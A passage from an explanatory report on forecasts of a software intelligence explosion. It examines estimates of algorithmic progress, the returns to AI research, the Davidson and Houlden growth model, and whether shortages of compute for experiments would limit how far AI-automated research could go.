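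Another problem with the estimate is that AI already has some of the advantages in the table. Today's models reuse weights in different parts of the network and learn by a method that updates the whole network at once, neither of which a brain can do. They also train on far more data. Yet by Davidson and Houlden's figures, AI training is thousands of times less efficient than human learning, so the brain must have some large advantage that AI lacks. The estimate assumes that a company could identify this advantage and combine it with the ones AI already has, but nobody knows if they are compatible.

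Some critics want a much wider range. One asked why better learning rules should give a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, since the known limits of physics hardly constrain the answer. Davidson agreed that this row is especially ungrounded, because it covers every improvement he hadn't thought of. He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess. He reran his simulations after raising the upper limit on gains beyond human learning from 10 OOMs to 16. The chance of fitting ten years of AI progress into one year rose by about ten percentage points, but the chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed.

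Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the estimate may be too high, because nobody has seen training efficiency improve this much. The largest gain they mention is 2 OOMs in three years, for matching GPT-2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain for reaching GPT-2's loss at a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or almost 3 OOMs. These figures measure how much less compute is needed for the same performance, so they probably understate how much more capability researchers could now get from GPT-2's budget. Outside AI, the cost of a transistor fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. This shows that a technology can improve enormously, but transistors started out very crude, whereas most of the estimated software gain comes after AI has matched human learning.

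### How fast software has been improving

Recent progress gives another way to judge the size of 6–16 OOMs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, fell about 3-fold a year. This compounds to 22,000-fold, or 4.3 OOMs, between 2012 and 2023. Other estimates are higher, including the about 6-fold a year that Genewein and colleagues cite.

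Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published estimates of software progress, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author, Anson Ho, also led the work behind the 3-fold figure. Counting all stages of training, his best guess is now 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He adds that his answer could easily change.

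Davidson and Houlden describe 6–16 OOMs as 6–16 years of progress, at a rate that includes growth in hardware as well as software. The table shows how long the same gain would take from software alone at different speeds, without any acceleration from automated research.

| Yearly gain from software | Years to gain 6 OOMs | Years to gain 16 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 13 | 34 |
| 6-fold | 8 | 21 |
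| 10-fold | 6 | 16 |
| 60-fold | 3 | 9 |

The estimates differ so much partly because the data are poor. AI companies often don't publish how much compute they use, and models quickly reach the top scores on benchmarks, which makes long trends hard to follow. One method picks a level of capability and tracks the least compute that anyone has used to reach it. There are usually only a few models to compare, and Epoch AI found cases where this gave absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold improvement a year. Another method fits a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Ho used this method for the 3-fold estimate, but his model assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. A critic argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

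The 60-fold figure comes from the first method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence, combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index of AI capability. It calculated a trend for each level of capability, and the average of these, using subjective weights, was 1.76 OOMs a year. In an online discussion of the post, its author said that the median was more robust to outliers than the average, and three of the levels had trends of only 16- to 26-fold a year.

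"Catch-up" progress reduces the compute needed to match a model that already exists. It can be very fast because developers can train a new model to imitate a better one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the earlier language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. A company trying to surpass the world's best model has no better model to imitate, although it could still train a small model on the output of a larger, slower one of its own.

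Estimates of software progress that agree may not measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known ones: the compute needed to train a model halves every eight months, algorithms improve about 4-fold a year, and efficiency improves about 3-fold a year. The first is about training compute, while the last comes from the price of using a model, so their agreement doesn't necessarily confirm a single trend.

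It's also unclear what all this progress consists of. At 10-fold a year, training would have become almost a million times more efficient between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out nearly six years apart. Ho finds that hard to believe, because the designs of the two models aren't very different. Better data may explain much of it. Patel and Han compared improvements in data with improvements in models. On what they call a naive interpretation, better data was responsible for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Forethought counts better data as software, so this is still progress of the relevant kind, although AI companies may have trouble repeating it. (A lack of data can also slow progress, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) doubts that it would prevent an explosion.)

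### Gains that depend on more hardware

The other explanation for fast software progress is that some algorithms work better the more compute a company has. If past progress depended on adding chips, we can infer little from its speed about how fast software would improve on the same hardware.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without various improvements. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Even after adding published estimates for some that they hadn't tested, such as better data, they could explain a gain of only about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

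They found most of the missing progress in the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, which almost all language models now use. The advantage of transformers wasn't constant. At one level of performance, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer, and at a better level it needed 29 times as much. Extending this trend to a 2023 training budget of about 10²² FLOP gave these gains:

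- 352-fold from the switch to transformers
- 3.7-fold from using the Chinchilla rule instead of an earlier one
- 2.6-fold from everything else they included

The product is about 3,360. Measured in orders of magnitude, the first two changes account for 88% of it, and both help more at larger scales. With only 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress over the same period might have been 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold improvement in computer chips that Moore's law would give in ten years.

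Ho and colleagues had looked for this effect earlier and judged it negligible, but they used data on existing models rather than running their own experiments.

The new result is also uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying the trend to 2023 budgets requires extrapolating it by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test improvements in data or in the later stages of training. Ho adds that AI improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute hadn't grown much, which better data would explain more easily.

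But dependence on scale could be even stronger than they found. They assume that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, give a constant 2-fold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

Forethought also used an earlier version of Gundlach's figures to calculate efficiency gains on fixed hardware. From 2017 to 2025, with compute growing as it did, algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient, doubling in efficiency about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, they became only 155 times more efficient, doubling about every 13 months, and the switch to transformers still accounts for nearly all of that gain.

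A simple model from Cunningham and colleagues shows how this could stop progress altogether. Let *A* be the quality of algorithms, *T* the training compute and *C* capability. The usual assumption is *C* = *A* × *T*, so better algorithms always help. In their extreme alternative, *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. If *T* is 100, improving *A* from 10 to 100 raises *C* from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving it to 1,000 adds nothing more until the company gets more chips.

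This makes past rates a poor guide to how quickly a company could approach the limit with the chips it has. It doesn't directly lower the 6–16 OOMs, because that range comes from a comparison with human learning, not from past rates. A company with 10²⁸ FLOP would also have enough compute to benefit from algorithms that are useless at 10¹⁸. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute may make a new set of algorithms worth finding, in which case an explosion that started with more hardware could go further.

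Past research may also have depended on growing compute because researchers expected compute to grow, and so had little reason to look for algorithms that get the most out of a fixed amount. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers working with fixed hardware would look for different algorithms, as university labs with small budgets already do to some extent. Nobody has tested how well this works at the largest scale, because leading AI companies have kept adding chips.

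## Diminishing returns and the point where progress slows

A company could have room to improve its software by 11 orders of magnitude and never use most of it. Better software gives the company more and better AI researchers, but those researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Progress speeds up if the researchers' ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding the remaining improvements, and slows down if the difficulty grows faster.

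Suppose each doubling of software also doubles the amount of research AIs do in a given time. If the next doubling of software requires 1.5 times as much work as the last one, it takes three-quarters as long. If it requires four times as much work, it takes twice as long, and if every later doubling follows the same pattern, the eleventh takes about a thousand times as long as the first. Software would then practically stop improving, even if it were still far from its effective limit.

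### The growth model

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes this race with a standard economic model of research. Leaving out some constants that only set the units, the model has three equations:

*dS*/*dt* = *a* × *R*^λ × *S*^(1−β)

*R* = *L*^α × *C*^(1−α)

*L* = *bS*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *S* is the level of software. One doubling of *S* is any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many AI researchers would.
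- *dS*/*dt* is the speed at which software improves.
- *L* is research labour, meaning the thinking that AIs do. It grows in proportion to *S*, because AIs now do all the research.
- *C* is experiment compute, which the model holds constant.
- *R* is the total research input from labour and experiments.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how much extra labour helps when there are no extra chips.
- λ, also between 0 and 1, reflects the waste that comes from many researchers working at the same time.
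- β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.
- *a* and *b* are constants that match the model to the speed of progress at the start.

Putting the second and third equations into the first, and dividing by *S*, gives the growth rate of software:

(*dS*/*dt*)/*S* = constant × *S*^(λα − β)

The returns to software research, *r*, are the ratio λα/β. If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and software grows faster as it gets better. If *r* is below 1, growth slows, and at exactly 1, software keeps doubling at a steady rate.

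The model is easier to follow in doubling times. Each doubling of software takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before, where *p* = λα. Davidson and Houlden use median values of 0.5 for α and 0.6 for λ, so *p* is 0.3. Each doubling then takes 3.4% less time than the one before if *r* is 1.2, and 5.3% more if *r* is 0.8.

*r* is useful because researchers can estimate it from history without knowing α, λ or β separately. They compare how many times software doubled with how many times the research effort behind it doubled. If *r* is 1.2, ten doublings of research effort produce twelve doublings of software.

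### Estimating r

An earlier Forethought paper, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in March 2025, made this comparison and concluded that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. Estimates of how long training efficiency takes to double vary widely by field. They include 16 months for image recognition, 4 to 6 months for translation, 4 months for Go and 25 days for the video game Dota, although the shortest times come from rougher analyses of short periods. For language models, the estimate is about 8 months for training, and the price of running a model of given ability has halved about every 3.6 months. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of 6 months for both training and running efficiency.

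Efficiency has improved faster in AI than in computing in general. In a study of many kinds of algorithm, close to half had become basically no more efficient over several decades, at least on very large problems. Around a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. If a company needed a very different kind of AI to make further progress, its new algorithms might fall into one of the slower groups.

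Davidson and Houlden start their own estimate of *r* from image recognition, which has the best data. Epoch AI found that training efficiency there doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. Davidson and Houlden then make five adjustments to this figure.

| Adjustment | Reason | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | Image recognition, as measured by Epoch AI | 1.4 |
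| Smarter AI | A gain in training efficiency can pay for a more capable model, which is worth about two doublings of researchers | 2.8 |
| Work after training | Fine-tuning, better prompts and the programs built around a model also improve it | 4 |
| No growth in experiment compute | Past researchers could run more experiments every year | 3 |
| Fixed scale of hardware | Past researchers could look for new algorithms that work only on larger computers | 1.7 |
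| Returns that worsen before full automation | Researchers will already have found more of the easy improvements | 1.2 |

The fourth adjustment uses two measurements of how quickly image recognition became more efficient. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months while researchers used increasing amounts of hardware. OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months. Multiplying 3 by the ratio of the two doubling times, 9/16, gives 1.7. The language model figures in the previous section support a cut of about this size, since holding compute fixed lengthened the doubling time from 7 months to 13.

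For the last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden assume that software is now about 10 OOMs below its limit and that *r* falls by a tenth of its present value with each OOM. They expect roughly 3 OOMs of progress by 2030, which lowers *r* from 1.7 to 1.2.

The upward adjustments multiply *r* by almost 3 and the downward ones divide it by more than 3, so the estimate ends close to where it began. This makes the estimate fragile. Without the doubling for smarter AI, *r* would be about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start. Without the reduction for fixed hardware, *r* would be 2.1. Apart from the starting value and the ratio of 9 to 16, the inputs rest mostly on judgement.

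As a check, Davidson and Houlden also estimate *r* by counting only how much more efficiently a company could run the same AI, and not any gain in capability. They get between 1 and 2, and think it fairly likely that *r* is above 1 even on this basis. But this estimate leaves out the three deductions for fixed compute, fixed hardware and worsening returns, which would reduce it to between 0.3 and 0.6. Outside machine learning, Epoch AI estimates *r* for the efficiency of running programs at 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for a standard class of logic problems and 3.5 for general problem solvers. Davidson and Houlden consider these figures broadly consistent with their median.

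To reflect the uncertainty, they let *r* range from 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 58% chance that *r* is above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reached a similar but more cautious view in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Estimates for image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) all leave a substantial chance that *r* is above 1, but the data are weak and the models behind them are probably wrong in important ways. Ho and Whitfill argue that new experiments would do more to settle the question than further analysis of old data.

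### How r falls to zero

If *r* stayed above 1 forever, software in the model would improve without limit in a finite time. To prevent this, the model sets a ceiling on software and lowers *r* as software approaches it. Each doubling of software reduces *r* by the same amount, chosen so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling, where no amount of research can improve software. *r* is half its original value after half the doublings needed to reach the ceiling.

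Progress therefore stops accelerating well before it reaches the ceiling. An *r* that starts at 1.2 falls to 1 after one-sixth of the distance to the ceiling, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. One that starts at 3.6 does so after 72% of the distance. If *r* starts below 1, progress never accelerates.

Nobody has direct evidence for this steady decline, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the assumption could be very wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early, for instance if many remaining improvements need huge experiments that the company can't afford. They might also stay high until software is within one order of magnitude of its limit.

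### The median case

The model also requires an estimate of how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over all the research. Under Forethought's definition, full automation provides 900 times as much thinking as the human staff did. Five AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed gave answers that imply a 10-fold speed-up in software progress when asked about it directly, and 28-fold when asked about each source of gain separately. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, estimates a 21-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden's equations give 15-fold.

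They nevertheless chose a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32. Earlier AI systems will have helped with research before they could do all of it, and will already have made some of the easiest gains.

The median ceiling is 11 years of AI progress away. A footnote in the paper converts years at four doublings a year, which would put the ceiling 44 doublings away. But the paper's results assume that software has recently doubled every three months and has contributed half of all AI progress, with better and more numerous chips contributing the rest. At that rate, a year of overall progress is worth eight doublings of software, and the ceiling is 88 doublings away.

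Only the higher figure is compatible with the published results, which give about a 20% chance of ten years of progress in one year. At eight doublings per year of progress, ten years requires 80 doublings. At four, even the highest ceiling in the range, 16 years of progress away, would allow only 64. The footnote probably counts doublings of effective compute, and the paper elsewhere treats each of these as about two doublings of software.

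With an eight-fold speed-up, the first doubling takes 11 days instead of three months. The figures below were calculated for this report by running the paper's published pseudocode from that point, with *r* at 1.2, *p* at 0.3 and a ceiling of 88 doublings.

| Time since full automation | Doublings of software | Years of AI progress | Share of the distance to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 35.5 | 4.4 | 40% |
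| 3 years | 51.0 | 6.4 | 58% |
| 5 years | 54.8 | 6.9 | 62% |

A year of progress at the recent rate is roughly one OOM of effective compute, so software gains between 4 and 5 OOMs in the first year, somewhat less than Greenblatt's guess of 6. It gains only another 2.5 OOMs over the next four years. If the ceiling were 44 doublings away, software would make 3.2 years' worth of progress by the end of the first year, 4.1 by the end of the third and 4.3 by the end of the fifth.

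In the median case, the large first-year gain comes mainly from the company suddenly having far more researchers, and the acceleration that follows adds little. Software progress starts at 8 times its earlier speed, peaks at almost 11 times after less than five months, and is back to 8 times by the ninth month. If it had stayed at 8 times all year, software would have doubled 32 times instead of 35.5.

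After about two and a half years, software improves more slowly than it did when people did the research. In the fifth year it doubles about 1.5 times, compared with four times a year before automation. By then the company has far more research labour than its human staff ever provided, but the remaining improvements are so hard to find that the extra labour doesn't help much. Software is still about 4 orders of magnitude short of the ceiling.

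The result depends heavily on how *r* declines. If *r* stayed at 1.2 until software hit the ceiling, all 88 doublings would take ten and a half months. With the steady decline, software gets less than two-thirds of the way in five years. Both runs start with the same company, chips and initial *r*.

The starting value of *r* matters just as much. If it begins at 0.4, the first year brings one year's worth of progress, and five years bring only 1.5 years' worth. If it begins at 3.6, ten years' worth of progress takes less than three months. Changing the initial speed-up has a smaller effect. A four-fold speed-up gives 2.4 years of progress in the first year, and a 16-fold one gives 5.9.

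### The published results

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from each of their ranges, and counted how often a given amount of AI progress happened within a short time.

| AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

The central forecast of *AI 2027* amounts to roughly six years of AI progress in eight months. For comparison, going from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT took about three years, and going from there to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took about another three. The forecast is more aggressive than the median result of Davidson and Houlden's model, which gives about a 20% chance of progress faster than *AI 2027* predicts.

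A reader discussing *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* online worked out where these probabilities come from. Three years of progress requires software to improve, on average, six times faster than before for a year. The median speed-up of 8 is slightly above six, so that much progress is more likely than not unless *r* is well below 1. The ceiling is too far away to affect the probabilities much.

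Ten years of progress requires more things to go right. When the reader removed the ceiling, the chance of ten years of progress was about 60%, roughly the chance that *r* starts above 1. When the reader restored the ceiling and fixed *r* at the top of its range, the chance was also about 60%, roughly the chance that ten years of progress remain to be made. Multiplying the two gives a little over a third. The gradual decline of *r* reduces this to the published 20%, because software needs some margin to make ten years of progress before it slows.

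Davidson and Houlden tested two other versions of the model. One allowed for the time it takes to retrain AI systems, which barely changed the results. The other starts before full automation, with AI that makes research 10% faster, and increases AI's contribution over five years. This left the chance of three years of progress in one year at about 60%, but raised the chance of ten years from 17% to 32%. Most of the increase probably comes from two changes to the inputs. Because this version starts earlier, when more easy improvements remain, Davidson and Houlden raised the median *r* to 1.7 and moved the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away.

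The model also leaves out several things that could make progress faster or slower. It doesn't include growth in compute, which would speed progress up. It assumes that each doubling of effective compute will improve AI as much as it has in recent years, which may be too optimistic if the company has to spend a lot of compute on generating good data. It also leaves out the possibility that AI finds a completely new way of making AI, or that present methods stop working soon after full automation.

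A critic in the same discussion objected that the equations and simulations make the forecast seem far better supported than it is. For example, some of the estimates of the initial speed-up come from asking only five people to guess. Davidson replied that the model is just four lines of code, that running it shows what the guesses imply, and that other people can enter their own. He also dropped the word "exactly" from the paper's original claim to evaluate exactly how dramatic the explosion would be.

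The critic is right about the probabilities, which are only as good as the ranges behind them. The model still helps show which assumptions matter. For instance, someone who thinks *r* is well below 1 should expect little progress from software alone, even if the ceiling is 30 orders of magnitude away.

### Sceptics of a long explosion

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, doubted that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden's model gives this result if *r* starts at 0.4, the bottom of its range. Davidson and Houlden reply that several orders of magnitude are more likely, because their median *r* is three times higher.

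The disagreement is smaller if "last" means "keep accelerating". In the median case, progress stops accelerating after less than two orders of magnitude. It then continues at many times its earlier speed for most of the first year, so the total gain is more than twice the gain made during acceleration. How far the near-term limit is above minimal superintelligence depends more on this total than on when acceleration ends.

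The philosopher David Thorstad objects more generally in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an intelligence explosion relies on implausible assumptions about growth, partly because good ideas get harder to find. The best-known example is computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

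This shows returns diminish, but *r* already accounts for that. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort. Over the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so *r* for chips was around 5. If chips could have done all the research on better chips, an *r* that high would have been more than enough for progress to accelerate. Thorstad's point is stronger as a warning about the future, since high returns in the past don't guarantee that *r* will stay above 1 for another 10 OOMs. Davidson thinks there is a good chance it won't.

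Cunningham and colleagues describe another way an explosion could end early. Training an AI system involves many different algorithms, and AI may be good at improving only some of them. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one. Even if it reduces that process's compute to zero, the run becomes only twice as efficient. Progress would look explosive for a while, then stall until AI learned to improve the other process.

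Some algorithms also have little room to improve. If the code that runs on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with this kind of work, where testing whether a change is an improvement takes few resources, and less with the basic design of models, where testing takes many. Very fast progress in the first kind of work would therefore be weak evidence that software as a whole was about to improve by many orders of magnitude.

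### How strong the loop is now

AI does only part of the research today, so *r* isn't enough to tell us whether progress is already feeding on itself. Cunningham and colleagues, in their September 2026 paper, work out the condition for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration. This is when better AI is enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. It requires that the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

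- how much algorithms improve in response to more research effort
- how much research effort increases in response to more capable AI
- how much more capable AI becomes in response to better algorithms

They calculate the first quantity by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be about threefold a year, which gives 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. A tenfold increase in effective compute has added about 15 points to this score, which makes the third quantity 6.5 on their scale.

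The middle quantity therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. This means that if algorithms become ten times more efficient, the resulting AI has to make research about ten times more productive. Otherwise the next tenfold improvement takes longer than the last.

The evidence on this quantity is poor. Anthropic's engineers estimated that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points on the index over the preceding period, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers, and one well-known study found that it slowed experienced programmers down. If productivity rose fourfold over 16 points, each point added about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4.

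Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. By their figures, a tenfold improvement in algorithms currently makes research about 3.7 times as productive. They also think the engineers' fourfold estimate is too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over the 16 points would be a gain of just 4% per point.

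But this conclusion is sensitive to the first quantity. The threefold annual gain in algorithms is an older estimate for pretraining alone, and Ho's more recent best guess for all stages of training is tenfold. If algorithms improved tenfold a year while research effort still grew threefold, the first quantity would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to 7% a point. The engineers' 9% would then be enough, but the METR survey's figures would not.

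The calculation could also be wrong in the other direction. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, AI companies are getting less progress per unit of effort than the calculation assumes, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

The 9% average also covers a period when AI was quickly becoming more useful. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If most of the fourfold gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues don't have the data to check this, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

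Other measurements from AI companies show that AI is doing more of the research, but not how much faster the research is going. Anthropic reports that the amount of code its engineers merge each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But code is only one input to research, and some of the added code may be unnecessary. In a comparison of decisions about what to do next in AI research, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. This comparison is more relevant to the hard part of research, but it covers single decisions rather than whole projects.

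Tests of complete research tasks give mixed results. Recent models generally do better on well-defined optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they still fail most complex debugging problems. These results are hard to convert into a speed-up, because a researcher who does half of a job much faster but still has to do the other half by hand needs at least half the original time.

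Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. Experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times faster by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave a median of 8%.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not lead to minimal superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. The acceleration requires only the narrow abilities, so they could improve fast while the broad ones improve much more slowly. They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities, though a very capable narrow system might also discover methods that help AI learn other things.

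## Computing power for experiments and work left to people

The growth model in the previous section holds a company's supply of chips for experiments constant. It assumes that extra researchers can make up for the lack of extra chips without limit, though each added researcher helps less than the last. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion think there is a limit. AI research is largely trial and error, so a researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether an idea works. A million AI researchers would soon have far more ideas than the company could test, and most of them would be waiting for chips. They could make each experiment less wasteful, but after that the number of chips would limit how fast they could work. Progress would then slow, because each new improvement takes more experiments to find than the last.

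Experiments already use most of the computing power that goes into research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and for training that never reached a product.

### What 1,000 times more labour buys

How serious the shortage would be depends on how easily research labour can replace experiment compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, and often use a production function that keeps σ constant:

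*R* = [γ*C*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*R* is research output, *C* is experiment compute, *L* is labour, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much compute matters at the start, when *R*, *C* and *L* all equal 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *R* = *C*^γ × *L*^(1−γ), the form Davidson and Houlden use in their growth model.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, and a company with a constant stock of chips increases its labour 1,000-fold.

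| σ | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | No cap |
| 1 | 32 | No cap |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

With σ at 2, ρ is 0.5, and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or 266. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1, and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), just under 2. A million times more labour would still give just under 2, because the labour term is already close to zero. Whenever σ is below 1, output cannot exceed γ^(1/ρ), however much labour the company adds.

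Equal weights are a convenient assumption. A company that spends efficiently divides its budget between compute and labour in proportion to their weights, and Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes 59–75% of research spending at leading AI companies. If γ, the weight on compute, is two-thirds, the cap at a σ of 0.83 falls from 32 to less than 8. At a σ of 1, the 1,000-fold increase in labour multiplies output by 10 instead of 32.

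Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case means for an explosion driven by software alone. In the notation of the previous section, where λ reflects the waste when many researchers work at once and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find, software runs away under these conditions:

- If σ is above 1, λ/β must be above 1.
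- If σ is 1, (1 − γ)λ/β must be above 1, which is the same as *r* being above 1.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative.

A negative β would mean that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI, and Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

These conditions are about endless growth, but the near-term limit depends on what happens within a few years. Research that ran at 30 times its old speed for a year could bring a very large gain even if it never got any faster, while research that could never exceed twice its old speed could not.

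### Four companies and two opposite answers

Nobody can observe σ directly, so Whitfill and Wu inferred it from what companies buy. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company will use more compute per researcher, and the increase will be larger if compute is a good substitute for researchers. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

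In the simpler analysis, compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computation. This gives an estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor (σ) of 2.58, well above 1.

Their other analysis replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which they define as proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. They reason that if the largest models become 100 times larger, a useful test of a new idea may need 100 times as much compute. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

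The answers differ because raw computation got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. If the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth and the largest training run grows 1,000-fold, an experiment at 1% of the frontier's size costs 100 times as much as before. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If they were buying cheaper computation, this suggests that they were using it in place of people. But if they were buying more expensive experiments, it suggests that people couldn't replace those experiments.

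Whitfill and Wu repeated both analyses with different data and methods.

| Variant | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Relative prices predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

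They describe all the variants as qualitatively similar to the main results. That isn't quite right, because the different calculation of compute prices moves the raw-compute estimate from well above 1 to slightly below it, and the theory gives opposite predictions on the two sides of 1. (The margin of error is wide enough that the true value could still be above 1.)

Whitfill and Wu also lacked data on the most important variable, each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that *The Information* had reported for OpenAI in 2024. A different but constant ratio wouldn't change σ, but if the ratio has shifted over the years, both estimates could be wrong. The assumption is a bigger problem for the near-frontier estimate, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed in ten years. It also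 puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the fit looks almost perfect.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two results. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the analysis shouldn't have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

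### Ways round the shortage of chips

Sceptics often take their estimates of σ from other industries. Epoch AI has cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and argued that a value this low would end a software explosion before efficiency improved tenfold. Tom Davidson responds in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economic estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap AI progress at between 2 and 100 times its present speed.

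Davidson's most direct reply is that the experiments researchers need take less computing power as software improves. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many tests at a given level of capability on the same chips. He expects sceptics to object that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better software can't increase their number because the frontier moves too. He answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

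This is good evidence against a σ close to 0, but it doesn't prove that small experiments are enough. Researchers who test ideas only on small models may underrate or miss improvements that help more at larger scales, as the switch to transformers did. But the advantage of transformers already grew with scale in small experiments, so a careful researcher could have extrapolated it.

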